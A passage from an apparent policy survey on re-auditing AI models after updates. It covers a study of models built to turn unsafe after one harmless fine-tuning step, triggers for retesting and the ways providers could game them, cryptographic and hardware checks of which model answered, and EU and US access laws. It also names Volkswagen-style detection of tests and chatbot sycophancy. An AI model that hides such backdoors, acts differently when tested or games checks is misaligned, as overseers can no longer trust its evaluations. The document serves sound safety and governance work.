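Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that black-box testing cannot show that a model will stay safe after small updates, however many questions the tester asks. This limits how useful an old safety test is once the model has been updated.

In a toy example, two models each multiply their input by two weights. Model A has the weights 1 and 1, and model B has 100 and 0.01. Both return every input unchanged, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Both then undergo the same training step, which subtracts from each weight 0.01 times the other weight. Model A's weights both become 0.99, and for an input of 1 it returns about 0.98. Model B's weights become 99.9999 and −0.99, and for the same input it returns about −99.

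The proof does the same with the matrices in a neural network's last layer. If that layer multiplies its input by *W*₁ and then *W*₂, a designer can replace these with *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹. The matrix *A* cancels out, so every answer stays the same, but the next training step has a different effect. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose *A* so that one step on a given set of data makes the model produce a forbidden answer. The data can be harmless and unrelated to that answer. They also show that the number of forbidden answers a designer can hide in a model grows with its number of spare weights.

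The theorem assumes some mild technical conditions and a network with enough spare weights. It proves that such models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. The designer has to choose *A* for a particular update. The theorem concerns tests done before the update, so an auditor who tests the new version afterwards can still find the harmful answers.

Bakman and colleagues trained two small open models to behave well until an update and badly after it. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the altered version of Llama 3.2 3B gave safe answers 95% of the time. After one training step on 32 harmless examples, it gave safe answers 9% of the time, while the ordinary version stayed at about 97%. When the update used maths problems, which were unlike the data in the original design, the effect mostly disappeared and the altered model still gave safe answers 92% of the time.

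The results for ordinary models suggest that a small, harmless update usually leaves safety intact. The researchers say they do not know whether hidden fragility of this kind ever arises by accident. For an auditor, the finding matters most when the developer might have a reason to deceive, because a clean result before the update then gives no assurance about the model after it. The finding applies equally when a customer fine-tunes a model that somebody else has tested.

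### Which changes should require a new test

Repeating every safety test after every edit would be too expensive. Facchini argues that new audits should follow changes to the model instead of a fixed schedule, but this requires a rule about which changes count. Existing rules use terms such as "substantial modification", whose legal meaning a later section covers. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing such terms with three triggers.

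| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in the answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Disclose the change in a log by a fixed deadline |

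A provider might loosen its chatbot's self-harm classifier because it has been blocking harmless questions. The weights stay the same, but changing a classifier sets off the component trigger, so the provider has to log the change, say within a week. The provider also reruns 400 fixed safety prompts. If harmful answers have risen from 4% to 9% and the threshold is 3 percentage points, this sets off the capability trigger, and the provider has to repeat the full evaluation. A drift test on 10,000 everyday prompts might miss the change, because the classifier blocked hardly any of them before or after it.

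The threshold has to allow for chance. If a system gives harmful answers 4% of the time and does not change, the second of two independent runs of 400 prompts will show a rise of at least 3 percentage points about one time in 50. With 100 prompts per run, this happens nearly one time in five. Small test sets would therefore cause many needless re-evaluations.

An update can also improve a model's overall safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had stopped, as Han, Jung and Lee warn in *SURE*. They propose comparing the two versions on each prompt in a frozen set, with a fixed rule for releasing the update, blocking it or referring it for further review. In the invented case, if an update fixed 16 old failures and introduced 16 new ones, the average would not change, but this comparison would reveal all 32 changes.

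Providers could avoid setting off the triggers. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a company might tune its model to the known test prompts while its behaviour on other prompts changed. They suggest rotating the prompts and letting approved testers keep some private. A company could also split a large change into small ones. Six updates that each added 1 percentage point would raise harmful answers from 4% to 10% without any single update crossing a 3-point threshold. To prevent this, the rule should compare each version with the last fully evaluated version, not the one just before it.

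Outsiders could check some of the drift reports. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that research papers relying on hosted APIs include a small set of repeatable probes and a machine-readable record of where the results came from. A probe might test whether a model still refuses a certain request. If many papers did this, independent researchers might be able to contradict a provider that reported no drift.

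The triggers would have handled the incidents of 2025 unevenly. GPT-4o's sycophancy in April would probably have set off the drift trigger, which requires only new documentation. A full evaluation would have been required only if the fixed safety prompts had covered sycophancy, which OpenAI was not testing for at the time. Anthropic's token-selection bug came from server code, which is not on the list of components. When someone at xAI edited Grok's prompt without permission in May, the company could not have logged the change until it found out.

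Adding every server setting to the list would close part of this gap, but most readers would miss the important entries. If the fingerprints Ristea and Mavroudis collected correspond to real configurations, a single snapshot could generate over a hundred entries in two months. Changes to prompts, classifiers and routing rules are easier to log because a provider normally makes them on purpose. The provider's deployment software could automatically record the date and the component changed, and the provider could disclose the wording of a secret prompt only to the regulator.

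## Proving which model answered: hashes, secure hardware and recomputation

The dated model name that an API returns with an answer and the provider's changelog are only claims by the provider. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that outsiders can check. In November 2026, Anthropic released prototype software that can prove which model produced an answer.

### Committing to a served system

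A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit produces a different string, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash in March can ask for the same version in June, and any edit to the contents would produce a new hash.

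A provider can also publish a hash without revealing what it hashed. For a short text such as a system prompt, however, an outsider could hash one guess after another until the result matched. To prevent this, the provider adds a long random number to the text before hashing and keeps the number secret. The result is a cryptographic commitment, which hides the contents but stops the provider from later pretending they were different. In the notation of the first section, a provider could publish

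C = H(C*w*, C*s*, C*c*, C*r*, C*f*)

where H is the hash function and the five inputs are separate commitments to the weights, system prompt, settings, routing rules and filters. Keeping them separate lets the provider reveal one component without the others.

An audit using such a commitment might go as follows:

1. On 1 March, the provider publishes C in a public log whose entries nobody can backdate.
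2. An auditor tests the system and prints C in the report beside the results.
3. The provider attaches its current value of C to every answer and signs it.
4. In June, a user complains about a harmful answer. The C attached to it differs from the one in the report, and the provider shows the regulator that only C*s*, the system prompt's commitment, has changed.
5. The regulator asks for both prompts and their random numbers, hashes them, and confirms that they match the two commitments.

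The regulator now knows which two prompts the provider committed to, and that the March results may not apply to the June system. But an unchanged C would not have proved that the servers were still running the March system, because a provider could attach the old C to answers from a new system.

Replicate's hashes have the same limit. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator can use them to verify that the served version is bit-identical to the tested one, but the evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the package it names. A server could load the right weights and then round them to save memory. It could also pick tokens with faulty code, as Anthropic's servers did in August 2025.

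### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program inside an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's public key.

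In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an audit that runs inside a secure enclave. The provider sends encrypted weights to the enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and grading code. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall score, with an attestation that lists the hashes of the model, questions and code. Later, a user can send a prompt to another enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches that of the audited model. The answer comes with an attestation linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit score.

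Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype that ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the cost of an ordinary GPU server, which produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from using CPUs, which were 21.7 times as expensive as the GPU even without an enclave (the figure given in the paper's introduction). The enclave itself only about doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold on GPUs that support enclaves. When they wrote, such enclaves could not span several GPUs, as the largest models require.

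Because enclaves have limited memory, the protocol also lets a provider audit a compressed copy of its model. An attestation proves that the copy came from the original, and Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's audit as a valid approximation. In their tests, the compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the full-precision model 58.9%, partly because of a difference in context size. If a provider audits the copy but serves the original, the score is again for a different system from the one users query.

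Attestation requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the enclave's defences. Researchers have broken enclaves by, for example, observing side effects of a computation or giving the processor false information about where data sits in memory. Because each attestation identifies the software version, users can reject versions with known flaws. Physical attacks are a harder problem. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's white paper on its H100 chip excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the chip's protection. This exclusion matters in an audit because the audited company may control the building where the machines stand.

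An auditor could insist on an independent data centre, or repeat the test on chips from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues note that using several chips makes the score more trustworthy but also increases the risk of a leak, because breaking one enclave is enough to expose the model's weights or the test questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing the weights, that a committed model produced an answer, and the checker does not have to trust any hardware. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying the matrices *A* and *B* gives *M*. The checker picks a random vector *v* and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Mv*. If *M* is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the check takes about *n*² steps, while multiplying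 them the usual way takes about *n*³. Proof systems for language models apply more elaborate random checks to the whole computation and use cryptography to hide the weights.

Cryptographic proofs of a model's output used to take too long to be practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter version would need 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs. This estimate multiplies the time for one pass through the model by 2,000. It is far too high for newer systems, because a provider can reuse one commitment to its weights and these systems prove thousands of tokens together.

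*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a 4,096-token sequence came from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents at that length. The proof covers every generated token, the random sampling and the point where the answer stops. Sable is not yet zero-knowledge, and someone who collected about 20,000 proofs could work out the model's weights. It therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

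Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes another model, or an attacker who tampers with the output. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

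Solberg, who works for the company behind Sable, describes several limits of FlashProve, a rival system. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters, using passages of 1,024 tokens. By default, a proof checks only the one token that follows the passage, so it establishes little about most of a long answer. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a proof still passes if the provider cuts an answer short.

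Both systems also produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one a provider would normally serve. Ordinary rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version disagrees with its original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. The conversion can still have little effect on average ability. On two other models, Solberg's MMLU scores stayed within 1.6 points of the originals. But an auditor relying on the proofs would have to run the safety tests on the whole-number version too.

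*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's project, tries to avoid this by proving answers from ordinary serving software. It also aims to cover the numerical precision, the hidden prompt and the reasoning budget. So far, one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters has taken 450 seconds, and part of the argument that the proofs reveal nothing secret is unfinished.

An overhead of 50 or 90 times sounds unaffordable, but a provider wouldn't have to prove every answer. Suppose it uses the wrong model for a share *q* of requests, and a checker picks *n* answers at random after the provider has sent them. The chance of catching at least one wrong answer is

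1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 1%, 300 proofs give a 95% chance. The proofs would cost about $19 at Sable's price for a 4,096-token request. The provider would have to store what it needs to prove any answer later, and it must not learn in advance which answers the checker will pick.

### Recomputing with a tolerance for noise

A checker who has the weights can rerun the model instead of asking for a proof. The rerun will not match exactly, because of the batch-dependent noise described earlier, so the checker needs a way to tell harmless rounding differences from a real change.

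In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer, the last set of internal numbers before the model scores the next token, and compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and tests whether its values are close enough to the recorded ones. This is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. The method tolerates differences between graphics chips but flags a changed model, prompt or precision.

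*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model using text that untrusted outside computers generated for rewards. The project used TOPLOC to check the text up to 100 times faster than the computers produced it, and could save more time by checking only randomly chosen batches. It penalized computers that failed a check.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that the recorded values show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A dishonest provider could take an answer from anywhere, run it through the advertised model afterwards, and send values that match perfectly. This would save no computing power, but a provider might have other reasons to change an answer.

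Their own method, Token-DiFR, also checks how the model chose each token. Many systems choose by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total, which can be written as

*z*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is the noise. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. Suppose the provider chose "large" with a total of 7.29 by the checker's calculation, while "big" has 7.31. Rounding could easily explain that gap of 0.02. A gap of 4 would suggest a different model, prompt or setting. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from computers known to be running the model correctly.

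In tests of Token-DiFR, over 98% of tokens matched when the provider followed the rules. When the provider broke them slightly, often more than 95% still matched, so the checker needs many tokens. Token-DiFR identified 4-bit quantization almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method worked less well when the correctly configured computers used different chips. On one model, its simple average then could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

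The seed has to be fixed before the provider answers, or the provider could search for a seed that fits the text it has already sent. Without shared seeds, a checker can measure how likely the answer is under the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues found that this method can take five to ten times as many samples, and that a provider can defeat the check by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model.

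Anyone can check an open model's answers by recomputing them. For GPT or Claude, only the provider or someone it trusts with the weights could do this. A regulator could also require the provider to put a reference copy of the model in an enclave and use that copy to recheck a random sample of answers. Only the rechecks would then need secure hardware.

### A changed prompt, a quantized model and a fallback

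Whether any of these methods would catch a particular change depends on how much of the served system it covers.

| Evidence | Changed system prompt | Quantized weights | Fallback to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Misses it | Catches a new file, but not rounding after the server has loaded it | Misses it |
| Attestation of one server's weights | Misses it | Catches a new file, and later rounding if it covers the server's code | Misses it if the router is elsewhere |
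| Attestation of the whole served system | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Zero-knowledge proof for each answer | Catches it only if the proof includes a committed prompt | Catches it | Catches it in answers with a proof |
| TOPLOC | Catches it if the checker has the agreed prompt | Can catch it | Can miss it if the provider reruns the text through the main model |
| Token-DiFR | Catches it if the checker has the agreed prompt | Catches 4-bit weights within about 300 tokens | Catches it given enough text |

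The prompt is the most serious omission. If xAI's account of the July 2025 incident is right, the company could have proved that Grok's weights produced every antisemitic reply, because only the instructions had changed. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove only the model's own computation, not the rest of the service, including tools that the provider runs for an AI agent. A provider could therefore prove that the right model wrote an answer while inventing the search results the model relied on.

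Proofs for individual answers would have been more useful against the invisible safeguard that Anthropic briefly planned for Claude Fable 5. Two of its three methods, steering vectors and extra fine-tuning, would have altered the computation, so a weakened answer would have failed a check against the original weights. A checker could have detected the third method, changing the prompt, only with a commitment to the prompt as well.

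A failed check shows that something changed, but not whether the change was justified. When a classifier sends a request to a weaker model, proof of which model answered lets a tester attribute the score to the right model. The tester still has to examine the request and the classifier's rule to judge whether the request should have been rerouted.

### Hiding the questions and the weights

Evaluators want to keep their test questions secret, because a provider can read any question sent through its API and could train its next model on it. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, might also be dangerous if they leaked. The provider wants to protect its model's weights, which may have cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem, which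 arises when each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret.

They compare it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some of the company's cars detected official tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and controlled their emissions properly only during those tests. An AI provider could do this more easily than Volkswagen, because it usually knows when evaluators are testing and runs the system itself. Evaluators may therefore want to hide their methods as well as their questions. A promise to delete their data may not reassure them, as ARC Prize showed when it withheld its private puzzles from Fable 5.

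Zero-knowledge proofs solve only half of this problem. They hide the weights from the evaluator, but the provider still has to run the model on the questions and can read them. Bucknall and colleagues discuss three designs that might protect both sides:

- A trusted intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but providers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to agree on someone neutral.
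- Cryptography might one day guarantee that a provider is not recording an evaluator's prompts. When they wrote, they knew of no existing work on this.
- Enclaves can keep both the model and the test private. In a 2024 proof of concept by Andrew Trask and colleagues, the enclave could run only benchmarks, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture.

Schnabl and colleagues also chose an enclave, which hides the questions, the grading code and the weights and releases only the overall score. That works for a fixed benchmark, but an expert probing for weaknesses has to read each answer before deciding what to ask next. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, would prefer evaluators to work on the provider's premises but consider that unfeasible for now. For remote work, they recommend combining enclaves and similar technology with confidentiality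 agreements.

Secrecy also makes evaluators harder to hold to account, since nobody can criticise a test they haven't seen. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that only the most sensitive tests should stay private. After an outside group, now called METR, evaluated one of its models, Anthropic said that providers could improve a test if they knew more about it. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the provider can share its knowledge of the model without seeing the test. Evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the provider already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think greater independence could be worth it.

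### What providers stand to gain

Cai and colleagues favour secure hardware as a way to prove which model is running, but acknowledge that it works only if providers adopt it. Outsiders can't add an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof to somebody else's service. Most evaluations depend on voluntary agreements, so a provider that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline to be evaluated.

Providers have some reasons to cooperate. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on verifying AI, describes proving the model version as technically tractable and commercially useful, partly because it would help a company notice tampering by its own staff. The same checks could also uncover honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that chose 1% of tokens at random from the leading candidates, and versions of their method detected it. A company that routinely rechecked its own answers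 this way might have found a fault like Anthropic's token-selection bug before its customers did.

These benefits come mainly from proving that the right weights ran correctly. A provider has less to gain from committing to its system prompts, filters and routing rules. It changes them often, and each new commitment would reveal the date of a change it might prefer not to announce.

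## Legal powers of access: the EU's 2026 regulation and US state laws

Providers can refuse most evaluators who ask for system prompts or an unfiltered model, but they cannot lawfully refuse the European Commission. It can now fine them for denying it access to a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as GPT or Claude). California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful models, but those laws mainly require developers to publish documents.

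### Article 92 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the text, as amended in July 2026, of the AI Office's power to evaluate models. The Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may check whether a provider is complying with the AI Act, but only if the information it demanded under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after a formal alert from a scientific panel that advises it. In both cases it must first consult the European AI Board, on which each member state has a representative.

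The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, so the provider knows a test is coming and roughly why. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 gives universities and campaign groups no right of access, but they can send the AI Office their findings or apply to become one of its experts.

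### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Each request must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. The access may extend to source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand the weights for a test that needs only an API.

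| What an evaluator might need | Can the Commission require it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filters switched off | Yes, if they would obstruct the evaluation | Ban on constraints that "materially impede" it |
| The system prompt | Very probably | Employee-level access |
| Existing records of changes | Probably | Employee-level access, and Article 91 |
| A version that stays fixed during the test | Probably | Power to set conditions |
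| A version the provider has already deleted | No | No duty to keep old versions |
| Tests the provider does not log | Yes, where necessary | Power to have logging disabled |
| Tests the provider does not know about | Not through a request | The request itself gives notice |

Providers must ensure that access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation", which can include filters. The Commission could therefore have Claude Fable 5's classifiers switched off to test for dangerous capabilities, or left on to test what the public receives, but it has to specify which it wants.

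The regulation does not mention system prompts by name, but Article 92 appears to cover a chatbot's prompt, router and filters. The Commission may also request access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", and some of the provider's employees must be able to read the prompt. Article 75 of the Act also gives the AI Office powers over products whose provider developed the underlying model. A provider might still argue that the prompt, router and filters belong to a product and that Article 92 covers only the model, and it may take a court case to settle where a model ends and a product begins.

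The regulation's most serious omission is that it does not require providers to keep old versions of their systems. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers in September. The AI Office asks for documents, finds them insufficient, consults the Board and requests access in January. By then the provider has changed the filter and deleted the September weights. The Commission can examine the January system as closely as an employee could, but it can no longer examine the version that gave the dangerous answers.

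The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation, including a request for access, restarts the five-year period, up to a normal limit of ten years in total. Providers retire models much sooner than that, so a case could continue for years after the model is retired.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and it might use these to make a provider preserve a model version. But it could do so only if there were an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. An ordinary duty to keep each released version for a fixed period would be much simpler.

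The regulation also doesn't require providers to keep a change log, though the Commission can probably read any log they do keep. The Commission can decide how a provider supplies information in real time, which could be a good way to receive a feed of changes to prompts and routing, provided the provider records them.

The Commission may require a provider to "disable any logging measures that could track or record the Commission's access". The draft described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* would have let the Commission require providers to "disable and remove" such measures. The final version omits the removal requirement, so tracking software could remain installed but switched off.

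Even with logging disabled, the provider's servers have to process the questions. To be confident that no copy remains, the Commission would have to inspect those servers or run the weights on its own servers. Running the weights itself would protect the questions but leave out the provider's routing and filters, so the Commission would not be testing the system that the provider serves to users.

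The regulation also does not require a provider to prove that the model it opens to the Commission is the one the public uses. The Commission could check this by sending the same prompts unannounced through an ordinary account and comparing the answers statistically. Article 92 does not rule this out. The comparison would be most useful for claims about the public product, since a model given to the Commission with its filters off should answer differently from the public one.

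The rules on experts are meant to keep out people with ties to the industry. The Commission must consider, among other things, any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. Experienced evaluators have often worked with these companies, so a strict ban could leave few people able to do the job.

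If the Commission reaches preliminary findings against a provider, the provider has at least 21 days to respond, up from 14 in the draft. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the file without redactions, although the Commission can withhold its own confidential documents. They could look for mistakes in the test's settings or grading, but could rerun the test only if the model version still existed and the Commission had released the questions.

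No evaluation under Article 92 was publicly known by early December 2026, but the Commission does not have to announce one and may have started work in private. Limited capacity also constrains the Commission. In a July 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for the most advanced models supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. The statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

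### Access and updates under the Code of Practice

Those rules form one chapter of a voluntary code, which providers can follow to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. The drafters assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) asks these companies to let outside evaluators assess a model before and after its release.

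Before release, qualified independent evaluators have to test the model for systemic risks. A provider can skip this if it has already assessed a model that is at least as risky, or if it has searched properly for evaluators and found nobody suitable. Evaluators should get enough time, which is at least 20 business days for most risks. They should also get access to the system prompt, the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's internal calculations. The provider should help them find refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

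After release, the provider gives an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It chooses the evaluators using criteria it must publish. It may not train on their tests without permission or retaliate against them for publishing, as long as they meet conditions such as not misusing private data. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

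This resembles the safe harbour that Abraham and Bucknall propose, but it seems to protect only evaluators the provider has accepted. Someone who tests through an ordinary account may still break terms that forbid benchmarking.

The Code also requires a report on each model, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. The report describes the versions on the market, the differences between their safeguards, and the system prompt. For each relevant evaluation, the provider includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. The provider must keep its more detailed technical documentation for at least ten years after release, so the documents may still exist long after the model is no longer available.

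A provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Possible reasons include further training, new tools and more computing power when the model answers. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

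These rules cover more than retraining. Raising a model's reasoning effort could require an update, and so could loosening a biology filter if the provider had relied on it to justify the release. But the provider is the first to judge whether a change is material. The edit that made Grok talk about South Africa might not have counted as material. Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and xAI could have argued that a few hours of irrelevant replies did not amount to it.

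The report does not have to give the API identifier of the version tested, and one report can cover many versions of a model. The report must include a changelog with version numbers and dates, but these are for versions of the report, not the model. The provider only has to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible and lists "use of publicly available APIs" as one possible way to show this. Using a public API is poor evidence on its own, especially if the API offers only an alias. A fixed model snapshot and a record of the settings would be better.

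### Substantial modification and the one-third rule

The term "substantial modification" has several legal meanings. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the AI Act defines it as a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The US state laws described below leave developers to set their own criteria.

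For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address a narrower question, which is when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this happens if the modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if

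*m* > *C*/3

where *C* is the computing power used to train the original model and *m* is the computing power used to modify it. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification has to take more than 10²⁵. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as an exceptional case that most fine-tuning will not reach.

Rewriting a system prompt, removing a filter or sending requests to another existing model requires no training, so *m* is zero. A company could make a hundred such changes without getting any closer to the threshold. Light fine-tuning adds very little to *m*, even if it greatly changes behaviour, as it did in the deliberately fragile models that Bakman and colleagues built.

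The one-third rule also does not apply to the company that developed the model. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), explains that the original provider's later changes always count as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o would therefore not have created a new model under the guidelines, however much computing power it took.

The Commission's computing-power threshold spares thousands of small companies from a provider's duties when they adapt a model for their own customers, and computing power is easier to measure than changes in behaviour. The Commission did not design the threshold to decide when a model needs retesting. For the original provider, that depends on its general duties under the Act and on the Code's rules about updates. Neither sets a measurable limit like the behavioural triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose.

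### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main provisions are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer that releases a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, must publish a transparency report giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

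The release date is the only required item that helps to identify a version. A developer does not have to name the snapshot it tested, provide the system prompt or describe the filters. It must explain in its framework how it decides that a model is substantially modified, but the law sets no minimum standard. A developer that loosens a classifier a month after release may or may not have to publish a new report, depending on criteria it wrote itself. The California State Assembly acknowledges in an analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

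Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, though they must keep the full text for five years. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban might apply to a company that claimed to have tested the public version of a model when it had tested a different one. It would not help much with an honest report that had gone out of date, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

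The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires almost the same report. Large developers must also file a statement with a new state office, but the statement covers their owners, addresses and contacts rather than their models. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could require developers to list their model snapshots and report when they changed their filters without a new law.

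New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But tampering with a model counts as an incident in New York only if it involves the weights and results in death or injury. A repeat of the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt would probably not qualify, since it changed only the instructions.

New York's law also excludes companies that only host other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Such a company does not have to report to the state when it quantizes an open-weight model. Most of the suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring study were on hosting services of this kind.

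Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that campaigners also wanted audits in California and New York, but both states dropped the provisions.

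The auditor checks compliance, which is different from testing the model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. If a company's own rules require two people to approve every change to a filter, an auditor could look for changes that only one person approved, which could expose a weak review process like xAI's. But the auditor could also find that every change was properly approved without learning that the filter had stopped working.

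DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar apart from the audits, so Illinois's transparency reports probably have the same gap as the reports under the other two laws. A yearly audit can also miss many changes made between audits. For example, Anthropic changed the filters on Fable 5 at least twice in the summer of 2026.

| Rules | What outsiders can see | Link to the version in use |
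|---|---|---|
| Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 | The Commission and its experts can get up to employee-level access | The Commission has to check for itself |
| Code of Practice | The AI Office sees the full report, and chosen evaluators can test the model | A description of versions on the market, but no required identifier |
| California | The public sees the framework and transparency report, with redactions | A release date |
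| New York | The public sees much the same, and the state also receives ownership details | A release date, though the state office could ask for more |
| Illinois | The public sees similar documents, and an auditor checks compliance from 2028 | Probably the same as California |

### Medical software that changes after approval

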